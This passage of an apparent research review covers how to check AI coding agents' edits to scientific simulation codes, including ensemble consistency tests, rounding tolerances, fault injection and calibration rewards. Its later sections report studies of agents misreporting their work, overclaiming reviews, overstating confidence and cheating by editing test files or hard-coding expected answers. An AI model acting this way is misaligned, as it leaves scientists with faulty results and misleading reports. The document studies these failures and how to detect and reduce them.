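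The separation may not explain the gain, because the pairs used different models from the single agents. The team never ran Fable or Astra alone in a harness. Without running code, Fable had a slightly higher Pass³ than any single agent that could run it. SimpleAgent raised the Pass³ of Claude Opus 5 by 11 points, and a similar gain would take Fable to about 91% on its own, higher than the better pair's score.

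The pair that used Fable as its tester submitted six wrong programs in 85 trials, while the other pair submitted ten. This is also puzzling, because Astra had been far better at writing tests, but the difference could easily be chance.

An experiment that kept the model the same provides better evidence for separation. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected wrong programs that five models had written for short programming tasks, then had the same models write tests. Tests written later in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone.

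Even in a new conversation, the model's tests caught about 13 percentage points fewer faults when it saw the faulty program along with the description than when it saw the description alone. This supports the decision to give the tester only a compiled program. Even with the code hidden, though, three quarters of the faults escaped. The tasks were also much simpler than a finite element solver, and the models were mostly small.

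Another possible benefit is that the coder is told by an outside source that something is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents 20 requests in a row on the same Python project, each building on the code from the previous ones. Depending on the model, agents working without feedback repaired 8 to 30% of newly failing tests by the next request. After a single message saying only that verification had failed, they repaired 28 to 60%. Requests that started from code with unrepaired errors failed about twice as often.

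A separate testing agent may miss a gap in the description that both agents work from, such as the term missing from the source for TMAP8's tritium model. The finite element tasks specify details such as node order and the shape of every array, but an agent working on a legacy code often has to work out such conventions from the code itself.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

Some of the most encouraging evidence for separate AI checkers comes from other fields. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents CRED, a benchmark for finding errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. The best AI verifiers found about 30% of planted errors in early 2025 and about 83% by February 2026. In July 2026, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found 99%.

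The 99% figure applies to papers with one planted error, and verifiers found a smaller share when a paper contained several. It does not cover false alarms, which the study measured with an older model. The verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding when a human could skip the review.

CRED shows that a strong model can find known types of error when it searches for them systematically. Simulation teams could draw up a similar list of errors, such as mixed units, outdated halos and lost factors of two. The astrophysics pipeline's near-perfect result on planted defects suggests that this can also work for scientific code. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make, as they were with Ning and colleagues' checks.

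Real errors were much harder to catch for the reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta tested. In 21,800 reviews, ten models judged programs that agents had submitted as finished. Half of the programs were wrong. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they were right only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all GPT models, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

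Using a different model as the reviewer made the reviews stricter but not much more accurate. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong programs and 37 to 52% of other models' wrong programs, but they also rejected far more of the other models' correct programs than of their own.

These results are probably a better guide than CRED to the errors that remain after an agent has tested its own code, because the wrong programs had already got past their authors' checks. But they come from general Python software, and only 15 of the 140 projects were scientific or numerical. A reviewer of a physics code can check it against conservation laws and exact solutions, which most other software lacks.

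Reviewers may also fail to use the tools they have. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI reviewers rarely ran the code they were judging. The best model, Claude Opus 5, flagged the faulty file in 91.9% of cases but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 75%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour. An incorrect comment similarly misled the agent that ported FESOM2.

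### An experiment to separate the explanations

In a small study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of them, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the stronger reviewer. The data also have problems, and Song excluded one set of reviews because it might not have been genuine model output.

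Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models review both their own and each other's programs on 116 programming puzzles. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table gives the share of correct programs:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
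| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by a different model worked better than self-review in the GPT-5.5 row but did damage in the Claude row. Claude's review never raised GPT-5.5's programs above the level Claude reached by writing them itself, which suggests that the reviewer's skill mattered more than its independence.

A decisive experiment on numerical code would use the same crossed design with agents that can run programs. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra could each write code under four conditions:

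| Who tests the program | Can the tester read the code? | What this condition adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent that wrote it | Yes | A baseline |
| The same model in a new conversation | Yes | A fresh start |
| The same model in a new conversation | No | Hidden code |
| The other model in a new conversation | No | A different model |

Every condition would need the same total budget, because otherwise two agents could do better just by doing more work. The tasks should include edits to existing simulation codes as well as new solvers, and some descriptions should deliberately omit a term or a convention. Another condition could give the tester a manufactured solution, to test whether an independent source of the right answer matters more than an independent agent.

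The main result would be the share of submitted programs that pass the tester's checks but fail a hidden evaluation. The researchers would also have to count the correct programs that each tester blocks, because a tester could avoid approving errors by rejecting every program. If one model in both roles does as well as two different models, a team can use its best model for both and hide the code from the tester.

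Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 12% from one of 7% would take about 540 independent trials per condition, so the 85 per condition in the finite element study would be too few. Repeated attempts at one task often fail in the same way, so researchers should add new tasks before adding more attempts.

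## When two sets of results count as the same

Every test of an edited program needs a rule for deciding whether the new results match the old ones. A rule that is too strict rejects harmless changes in the last digit, and one that is too lenient accepts real faults. The three main standards are bit-for-bit identity, agreement within a tolerance, and statistical agreement over many runs.

### Identical bits

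The strictest standard requires every stored number to match in every bit, so nobody has to choose a tolerance. Simulations can often meet this standard. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) write in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* that this climate model (CESM) should give bit-identical output whenever the same version runs with the same settings on the same machine and number of processors. An edit that only renames variables or adds a switched-off option should normally leave every bit unchanged too.

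Some teams require bitwise-identical output even across languages. *ForTress* (2026) applies this standard to Fortran code translated into Python. As a baseline, Claude Opus 5.5 translated the code directly, with feedback on every mismatch and no limit on repairs, but seven routine calls across two benchmarks still failed. Koldunov and colleagues left FESOM2 in double precision partly to keep a bit-identical reference.

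Many legitimate edits break this standard. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give an example from MPAS-A, a global atmosphere model. One routine sets a minimum viscosity in the top three layers of the atmosphere, equal to 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3 of a constant. A more general version works for any number of layers by subtracting a fraction from 1. The two are equal in algebra, but not on a computer:

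```python
2/3        # 0.6666666666666666
1 - 1/3    # 0.6666666666666667
```

The rewritten model's results did not match the old one's bit for bit, even with compiler optimisation switched off. A new compiler can also change the results, for example by using a fused multiply-add, which multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. Changing the number of processors can change them too, because it regroups the sums.

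Programmers can make sums independent of the number of processors, at a price. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) describes two ways. One is to fix the tree of additions, so that the program always combines the same partial results in the same order. Processors may then have to wait for one another. The other is to make the additions exact by first rounding every number to a multiple of a fixed unit. This works like adding prices in whole cents, where the order makes no difference as long as the total fits in the available digits:

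```c
q = (M + x[i]) - M;    /* x[i] rounded to a multiple of a fixed unit */
r = x[i] - q;          /* the part that the rounding removed */
high += q;             /* exact, so the order does not matter */
low  += (m + r) - m;   /* the same again with a smaller unit */
```

This loop needs seven additions and subtractions per number, compared with one for an ordinary sum. The slowdown is smaller if the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. All processors also have to use the same constants M and m, which depend on the size of the largest number. Leaving out the second part would take fewer operations but would be risky. *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs* (2018) notes that a single part may keep only one significant bit of the result in unlucky cases, while two parts are about as accurate as an ordinary sum.

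Reproducible sums don't stop a compiler from changing the rest of the arithmetic. Switching to them also changes the program's results once, so a team needs another standard to check that edit.

### A tolerance based on rounding error

For a sum, the tolerance can come from a calculation. Every computer addition returns the exact result multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is no larger than u. In double precision, u is 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. In a sum of n numbers, each number goes through at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order. It therefore contributes an error of at most about (n − 1)u times its own size, and the errors add up to

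|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) u (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

If all the numbers are positive, the bracket equals the exact sum, so the relative error for a million numbers is at most 999,999 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding the numbers in two different orders can produce errors in opposite directions, so the two results can differ by at most about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ relative to the exact sum.

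Suppose an agent parallelises a loop that adds up the water in a million equally full grid cells, and the new total is lower by one part in a million. That is about 4,500 times more than reordering the additions could cause, but a loop that skips the last cell would produce this difference. The faulty loop would pass a test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and fail one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹. Such a small loss can matter because a model that loses a millionth of its water at every time step has lost about 9.5% after 100,000 steps.

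The tolerance can often be tighter, because the bound depends on how many additions each number goes through. If 1,000 processors each add 1,000 numbers and then combine their results in pairs, no number goes through more than 1,009 additions, and the bound falls to 1.1 × 10⁻¹³.

In other cases the bound is too loose to be useful. In single precision, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound for a million numbers added one after another is 6%. When positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, as the heat entering and leaving an ocean can, the bracket may be a million times larger than the net heat. Reordering could then change the net heat by one part in 10,000, so a difference of 10⁻⁶ would not be suspicious.

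The bound also assumes that both versions add the same numbers. For a whole routine, where the numbers may differ slightly, Linck and colleagues measured the tolerance instead. They compared all 231 pairs of their 22 builds of the Fortran rain routine and recorded the largest difference for each output variable. They accepted a translation only if each variable differed from the Fortran reference by no more than that amount.

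This is better than picking a round number, but the tolerance holds only for one set of inputs, one call of the routine and one machine. It also depends on every build being sound. Baker and colleagues found that CESM's results changed drastically with one version of the Intel compiler at a high optimisation level, and they suspected the compiler. Including a build like that would widen the tolerance enough to hide real faults.

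### Why a last-digit change grows in a climate model

Tolerances stop working when a small difference grows quickly. A one-line formula shows how this happens:

new x = 4x(1 − x)

From almost any starting value between 0 and 1, the formula produces an irregular series that stays in this range. A small difference between two starting values doubles at each step on average. Two series that start 10⁻¹⁶ apart no longer resemble each other after about 53 steps, because 2⁵³ is about 10¹⁶. Both are correct, but comparing their values at step 100 is pointless.

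The statistics of the two series still agree. In a long series, about a third of the values are below 0.25 and about 10% are above 0.975. If an agent changed the 4 to 3.9, no value could exceed 0.975, so anyone checking the proportion of high values would find the fault.

The atmosphere is chaotic in the same sense, but unlike the errors in an unstable program, the difference between two runs stops growing once it is as large as ordinary variation in the weather. In *Nine time steps*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) changed the initial temperatures in CESM by about 10⁻¹⁴. After ten time steps, or five simulated hours, the global averages of nearly all variables agreed to only a few digits.

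### The ensemble consistency test

CESM's developers used to check a port to a new machine by simulating about 400 years and asking a senior climate scientist to approve the results. Baker and colleagues replaced this with a statistical test:

1. The developers run the accepted version 151 times for one simulated year. The runs differ only in tiny random changes to the initial temperatures, of order 10⁻¹⁴.
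2. They average each of 120 atmospheric variables over the globe and the year, which gives 120 numbers per run.
3. They rescale the variables to a common spread and combine them into uncorrelated quantities called principal components. They keep the first 50.
4. They run the changed version three times and calculate the same 50 components for each run.
5. A component fails in a run if it is more than two standard deviations from the average of the original 151 runs.
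6. The changed version fails the test if at least three components each fail in two or more of the three runs.

The components can reveal unusual combinations. Price-Broncucia and colleagues point out that heavy rain and a cloudless sky may each be normal but are suspicious together.

The last two steps keep false alarms rare. If the scores follow a bell curve, a component fails by chance in a single run about 4.6% of the time, and in at least two of three runs about 0.6% of the time. The chance that three or more of the 50 components fail in at least two runs is about 0.35%. In practice the scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and Baker and colleagues chose the settings to give a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

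The test passed all five changes that should not affect the climate, such as a different compiler. It failed ten of eleven changes to physical settings that scientists expected to affect the climate. It also led developers to several real errors when CESM failed the test on every supported machine after a sea-ice code update that was not supposed to change the climate. The ice code's own tests had missed these errors, much as the tests of separate routines missed the surface temperature fault in NICAM.

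Price-Broncucia and colleagues later tried the test on the viscosity routine in MPAS-A. They compared the correct rewrite with one whose layer count was off by one:

| | Correct rewrite | Off-by-one rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viscosity fractions, from the top layer down | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Root-mean-square difference from the old version in horizontal wind after six hours | 0.1243 m/s | 0.1244 m/s |
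| Largest difference in horizontal wind | 8.4 m/s | 10.8 m/s |
| Share of ensemble tests failed | 0.22% | 100% |

The two rewrites have such similar values on the first two measures of difference that a developer could not reliably tell which one was wrong. Any tolerance wide enough to accept the correct rewrite's root-mean-square difference would almost certainly accept the faulty one's too. The ensemble test separated the two rewrites completely.

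### What the ensemble test can miss

Baker and colleagues' test missed only one physical change, which was to a setting that smooths the winds. That setting mainly affects small-scale extremes such as heavy rain, which disappear in a global annual average. *HECT* (2020) argues that global averaging discards information and makes the test more likely to miss changes to the climate. Price-Broncucia and colleagues answer that averaging has rarely caused problems in atmosphere models, but acknowledge that it hid changes in an ocean model. CESM's ocean test therefore compares individual grid locations.

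Milroy and colleagues shortened the runs to nine time steps, which cut computing time by a factor of about 70 and detected the change in wind smoothing much more reliably. But a short run can expose only faults that act quickly. Making all surfaces north of 57° N absorb all sunlight had almost no effect on the short test, because it covers the first hours of 1 January, when those regions are nearly dark. The short test can also be too sensitive, as when it rejected a change of random number generator that made no detectable difference to the annual averages.

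A failed test does not show which version is right. MPAS-A failed 88% of tests on a new computer that used fused multiply-adds, but only 0.1% when they were switched off. In theory, the fused operation is more accurate because it rounds only once. A failed test also does not show where the cause is. *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model* describes detection as only the first step, because the model has millions of lines of code.

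Lower precision remains unsolved. The tiny changes that make the runs differ would vanish in single precision, so all the runs would be identical. For this reason, Price-Broncucia and colleagues could not test a single-precision version of MPAS-A, as they had hoped to do.

For the NICAM port, Ren and colleagues used a simpler comparison inspired by the CESM test. They ran the Fortran and C++ models 100 times each for ten simulated days and compared 59 quantities, such as energy budgets and global averages, over the last five days. In both models, 95.3% of the results were within two standard deviations of the Fortran average.

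This is good evidence that the port has no large fault in the quantities Ren and colleagues compared. But the combined percentage would barely change if one quantity had a small fault. If a single quantity shifted by half a standard deviation, about 93% of its results would still be within the limits. They also compared the distributions of each quantity, which is more informative, but they set no pass mark and did not report testing the comparison on a deliberately faulty port.

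### Injecting the same faults into old and new code

All the comparisons so far use normal runs. An edited program could match the original on these and still behave differently when something goes wrong. *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection* (Coleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by corrupting the same numbers in an old and a new version of GAMESS and comparing how the two respond.

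To find the arrangement of electrons in a molecule, GAMESS starts with a guess, calculates the forces this arrangement would exert on each electron, and stores the result in a table called the Fock matrix. It then works out a better arrangement and repeats the process until the arrangement hardly changes. A language model agent, working under supervision, had converted the low-level routines that calculate electron interactions to modern Fortran. The loop that calls these routines was the same in both versions.

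The team placed the faults in that shared loop, at up to twelve points, so both versions of the routines received identical corrupted input at the same moment. Each fault changed a number by a relative amount of 2⁻ᴮ, so a larger B meant a smaller fault.

The solver normally recovers from a single fault because each round shrinks the remaining error by a factor ρ. This is the opposite of what happens in a climate model, and it makes the cost of a fault predictable. Doubling the size of the fault should add

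ln 2 / ln(1/ρ) rounds

For the two test molecules, ρ was 0.390 and 0.627 in the solver's simplest configuration. The formula gives 0.74 and 1.49 extra rounds, and the team measured 0.82 and 1.50.

The study included more than 2,200 runs, most of them to test how GAMESS responds to faults in general. The comparison of old and new routines used 200 pairs, covering two places in the loop, five fault sizes, two stages of the calculation, five random seeds and two solver configurations. All 200 pairs matched in outcome, number of rounds, number of injected faults and final energy, down to the last bit. In 40 of these pairs, the fault led both the old and new routines to the same wrong energy without a warning.

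Ordinary tests would not have provided this evidence, because the corrupted input makes the routines handle cases that a normal run may never produce, including different sets of interactions being small enough to skip. The method also exposes faults in the test setup. In a follow-up comparison of 40 pairs, 15 differed because the two versions used different releases of the injection software. After the team fixed this, 17 still differed because the two programs had been compiled at different optimisation levels. With matching compiler options, all 40 agreed.

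Still, the 200 pairs all test one supervised conversion of one main file on two small molecules, so they do not show how often agents' conversions are faithful. Bit-for-bit agreement was a realistic aim because both versions were in Fortran and used the same compiler. For a port to another language, the team would need to decide how similar two responses to a fault must be to count as the same.

### False convergence

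The same study shows that lower precision can make a solver's stopping rule fail. Coleman and colleagues reduced the precision of the Fock matrix in every round and recorded the error in the final energy.

| Storage format | Significant binary digits | Error in the energy | When the solver stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single precision | 24 | 0.00000006 hartree | Two rounds late |
| Half precision (fp16) | 11 | 0.0059 hartree | Without a warning |
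| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.073 hartree | Seven rounds early |

The last error is about 46 kilocalories per mole, while chemists often aim for about 1. The solver stops when the arrangement of electrons hardly changes between rounds. With only eight binary digits, rounding removes small changes, so the solver stops long before it reaches the right answer.

An agent asked to make such a program faster could easily mistake this for a success, because the program would use less memory, need fewer rounds and report that it had converged. The agent would find the fault only by comparing the energy with that from a more precise run.

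### Choosing a standard for an edit

The right standard depends mainly on what the edit is supposed to leave unchanged:

| Edit | What the new version should reproduce |
| --- | --- |
| Tidying code without changing its arithmetic | Every bit, with the same compiler, options and number of processors |
| Reordering a sum or using more processors | The sum, to within its rounding bound |
| Moving to another compiler, language or type of processor | Each routine, to within the reference's own variation between builds, and the statistics of the whole model if it is chaotic |
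| Lowering the precision | The results that matter for the intended use, to within an error that scientists set in advance |
| Changing the equations | Only the results that the change should not affect |

Agents often combine several of these edits, and the combined change then has to be judged by the most lenient standard that any of them requires. It is safer to have the agent tidy the code first, check that the results are identical bit for bit, and only then let it change the order of the arithmetic. Koldunov and colleagues did something similar when they translated FESOM2 into C before making it parallel.

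The acceptable error depends on how the results will be used, and no formula can determine it. The rounding bound gives the largest difference that reordering can cause, but a geologist or a climate scientist may tolerate far more. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) notes that statistical tests work reasonably well for changes that should not affect the scientific conclusions, such as a compiler upgrade. Someone still has to decide which variables to compare, which version to trust as the reference, and whether to accept a more accurate operation that makes the model fail. These decisions should be made before the agent sees the differences.

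## Whether agents can be trained to report doubt

A tolerance determines whether a measured difference matters, but no set of tests measures every difference. The agent that made the edit often has information about what the tests missed, because its session records which tests it ran, which constants it guessed and which odd results it dismissed. If the agent reported this, a scientist would know where to look.

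### What a useful report contains

Suppose an agent moves an ocean model's surface heat routine to a GPU. "All tests pass" gives the scientist little to work with. A better report might contain the following:

| Part of the report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Quantities that moved | Total heat changed by 3 parts in 10¹¹, within the rounding bound. Sea ice thickness changed by up to 2% in 14 cells, cause unknown. |
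| Untested regimes | Tests covered ten days in January on four processors. None had river runoff switched on. |
| Assumptions | The input temperature is in kelvin, according to a comment. No code confirms this. |
| Confidence | 70% that the yearly mean surface temperature stays within the team's tolerance. |

The agent reports its confidence in a specific statement that a longer run can prove right or wrong. A report such as "90% sure the port is correct" can't be scored until people agree on what "correct" means.

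Ordinary software can compare the outputs and list the tests that ran, so the team does not have to rely on the agent for the first two rows. The agent has to supply the assumptions and the confidence.

Agents can document their choices. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) had agents follow a detailed guide to build a simulation of a reactor that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. The agents used simpler components in place of two that the guide required, and recorded their reasons. One reason was that derivatives worked out by hand can be silently wrong.

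### How agents report their work now

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69% had overstated what the work achieved. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should "start normally", but it hung when the user tried it.

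In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and state the scope of their review. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file completely unread. Despite the request, the agents either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in 80% of those incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

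Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compared final reports with the session records. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records.

Stated confidence is also too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked each model to estimate the chance that a patch written by the same model was correct. On 100 software tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its patches were correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models may do better.

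An agent can misread a task the same way on each attempt, so repeating the task does not necessarily reveal doubt. For *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 tasks. On 19 of them, it submitted a patch every time and every patch failed. The five wrong patches for a task tended to resemble one another.

Some agents also game the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files or hard-coding the expected answers. Codex and Claude Code both cheated explicitly. *SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming by the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests, though honest mistakes can also widen that gap. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

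Much of the false assurance probably comes from agents not noticing their errors. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages. After a stage that failed its hidden tests, they missed the earlier errors in 94.9% of the following stages. Training an agent to be candid cannot make it report an error it has not noticed, so the agent also has to get better at finding errors.

### Why rewarding passed tests discourages doubt

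Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a typical reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Take the heated-rod program that divides by Δx instead of Δx², and suppose the only test uses a grid with Δx = 0.1. A common training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Four attempts might turn out like this:

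| Attempt | Report | Reward | Training signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restores the square | "Fixed" | 1 | +1 |
| Multiplies r by 10 | "Fixed" | 1 | +1 |
| Changes the wrong line | "Fixed" | 0 | −1 |
| Leaves the code alone | "The rod cools too slowly and I could not find out why" | 0 | −1 |

Rewarding an agent only for passing tests reinforces the false factor of 10 as strongly as the correct repair, and discourages honest admissions of doubt as strongly as false claims. The fitted factor of 0.27 in CLAX-PT would have earned full reward because every test passed.

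Rewarding only success also favors guessing over stopping. An agent with a 10% chance of success expects a reward of 0.1 for submitting something and 0 for stopping. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this encourages overconfident guesses. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed the effect when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and it became more overconfident even as its answers improved.

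### A score that rewards honest confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the statement proves right. The Brier score measures how far a stated probability q was from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (q − outcome)²

Lower is better. An agent that says 90% and is right half the time has an expected score of

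0.5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.005 + 0.405 = 0.41

If it says 50%, the expected score is 0.25. In general, when the true chance of being right is p,

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so the agent does best under this score by reporting honestly.

Calibration alone does not make an agent's stated confidence useful. An agent that is right half the time and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help a scientist choose which edits to check. If it instead says 90% for half its edits and 10% for the other half, and is right at those rates, its expected score falls to 0.09 and the scientist knows which half to check.

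Damani and colleagues made the score part of the training reward by subtracting it from the usual 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is still highest for the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence reports, but it lacks this property. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher, at 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

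### Training signals for numerical work

Researchers have tried several training signals that could make agents better at finding or reporting numerical errors, but they have tested few of them on numerical code:

| What training rewards | Where researchers have trained models this way | Status for edits to simulation codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy at hidden grids and parameters | New solvers for physical equations | Untested on edits |
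| Detecting planted numerical faults | No direct test in the work described here | Proposed |
| Writing tests that reject faulty code | General software | Proposed |
| Calibrated confidence | Questions, mathematics, short programs, text games | Proposed |
| Stopping when no edit is justified | Tested through instructions, not training | Proposed |

The best evidence on numerical code concerns hidden parameter points. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained language models to write solvers for eight families of equations. The training system ran each solver on grids, parameters and starting conditions that the model had not seen and compared the output with a reference solution. A program that crashed or returned infinite values earned nothing. Otherwise the main part of the reward fell smoothly with the relative error:

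accuracy reward = exp(−error / T)

The constant T sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If T is 0.1, a solver that is 1% off gets a reward of 0.90 and one that is 50% off gets 0.007. A further factor reduced the reward if the output fitted the equation worse than the reference did. The full reward cut the normalised error by 38% compared with rewarding any program that ran and returned finite numbers.

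If the tests used grids hidden from the agent, it would no longer be rewarded for the false factor of 10 in the rod program. For legacy code, the old program could supply reference outputs at settings the agent never sees, at least for routines that take little compute. But Cai and colleagues trained models to write accurate solvers, not to report when a solver might be inaccurate.

Hidden tests also have to be right, or training will penalize correct work. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) examined SciCode, the benchmark that Ning and colleagues used, and found 262 defects. Of these, 192 caused correct solutions to fail, and spotting 150 of those 192 required knowledge of physics or mathematics.

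Another approach trains agents to write better tests, a skill that varied widely among the models in the finite element study. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a test earns nothing unless it fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. Its reward then depends on how well it separates correct from incorrect patches:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of correct patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected)

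A test that accepts everything or rejects everything scores only 0.5, so the formula discourages both lenient tests and indiscriminate alarms.

The design of the reward strongly affects how many faults a trained model's tests catch. *MIST-RL* (2026) rewards each test for catching planted faults that earlier tests missed, and penalises redundant tests. *Ockhamareto* (2026) compared this method with its own, which gives each test more precise credit for the faults it catches. The untrained model's tests caught 14.5% of the planted faults. Training with one reward for the whole set of tests raised this only to 18.9%, while MIST-RL reached 31.3% and Ockhamareto 49.9%. Both papers used general programs, where a planted fault might be a reversed comparison.

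For simulation code, the planted faults could be lost factors of two, outdated halos and missing reduction clauses. Coleman and colleagues gave their faults a relative size of 2⁻ᴮ, where B = 24 resembles single-precision error and B = 52 is close to ordinary rounding in double precision. Training could start with large faults and move towards the smallest ones that matter. Training would also need to include harmless edits, such as reordered sums, because an agent could otherwise earn full reward by always reporting a fault.

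Castro and colleagues used planted errors to test how well agents could debug a physics simulation, and found both abilities and limits. They did not train the agents to do better.

### Training for calibration and abstention

Rewarding models for calibrated confidence works well on tasks with short answers. Damani and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, training with their reward gave a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with their reward and 63.0% with ordinary training.

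On code the same reward had a cost. Ma and colleagues trained a model on programming problems in several ways, with these results on one benchmark:

| Reward | Correct programs | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 22.8% | 0.48 |
| Correctness only | 32.0% | 0.39 |
| Correctness and confidence in one reward | 26.7% | 0.23 |
| Separate rewards for the program and the confidence | 31.4% | 0.22 |

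Ma and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy as a conflict between two goals. Correct answers tend to be more confident, so training for correctness also raises confidence, but an overconfident model needs to lower it. They apply the correctness reward only to the text of the program and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. The model's confidence was still off by an average of 22 percentage points on short programs with clear tests.

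Agents also have to predict the result of many steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to estimate at every step how likely it was to finish a household task in a text game. Training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The agent's estimates identified from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

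That weakness would matter for simulation code, because a scientist can often guess that a new ocean mixing scheme will be harder to port than a file reader, but mainly needs to know whether a particular port went wrong.

An agent in doubt should sometimes leave the code unchanged. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed the working code anyway in 35 to 65% of cases. In simulation software, each such edit could introduce a silent error.

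A reward could make stopping worthwhile. If a correct edit earns 1, stopping earns 0 and a wrong edit costs 3, an agent with probability p of being right should submit only if

p − 3(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 75%

The penalty would have to reflect how much harm a wrong result does. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that training should reward checking as well as producing patches, but they tested only instructions, not training.

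### Written instructions as a cheaper alternative

Most scientific teams cannot retrain a model, but they can give it rules. Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from a cancer research centre, notes that Claude tends to write code that handles unexpected input with default values. That keeps a web server running, but in science it can hide an error:

```python
dt = config.get("time_step", 60)   # uses 60 if the setting is missing
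dt = config["time_step"]           # stops if the setting is missing
```

The guide therefore tells the agent to stop with a clear error message and never to substitute a value silently. A team could add rules for numerical work:

- Never widen a tolerance or change a reference value to make a test pass.
- Stop and ask if two sources give different values, units or signs for the same quantity.
- List every number that comes from neither the derivation nor the original code.

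The rule about tolerances would address only a small part of the problem, because lenient tests contributed to few of the wrong submissions in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*.

Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first, then fix it or stop if there was nothing to fix. With this instruction, the share that correctly left the code alone rose from 65% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 61% to 89% for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling agents only to reproduce the bug did not help, so they apparently needed to be told that they could stop.

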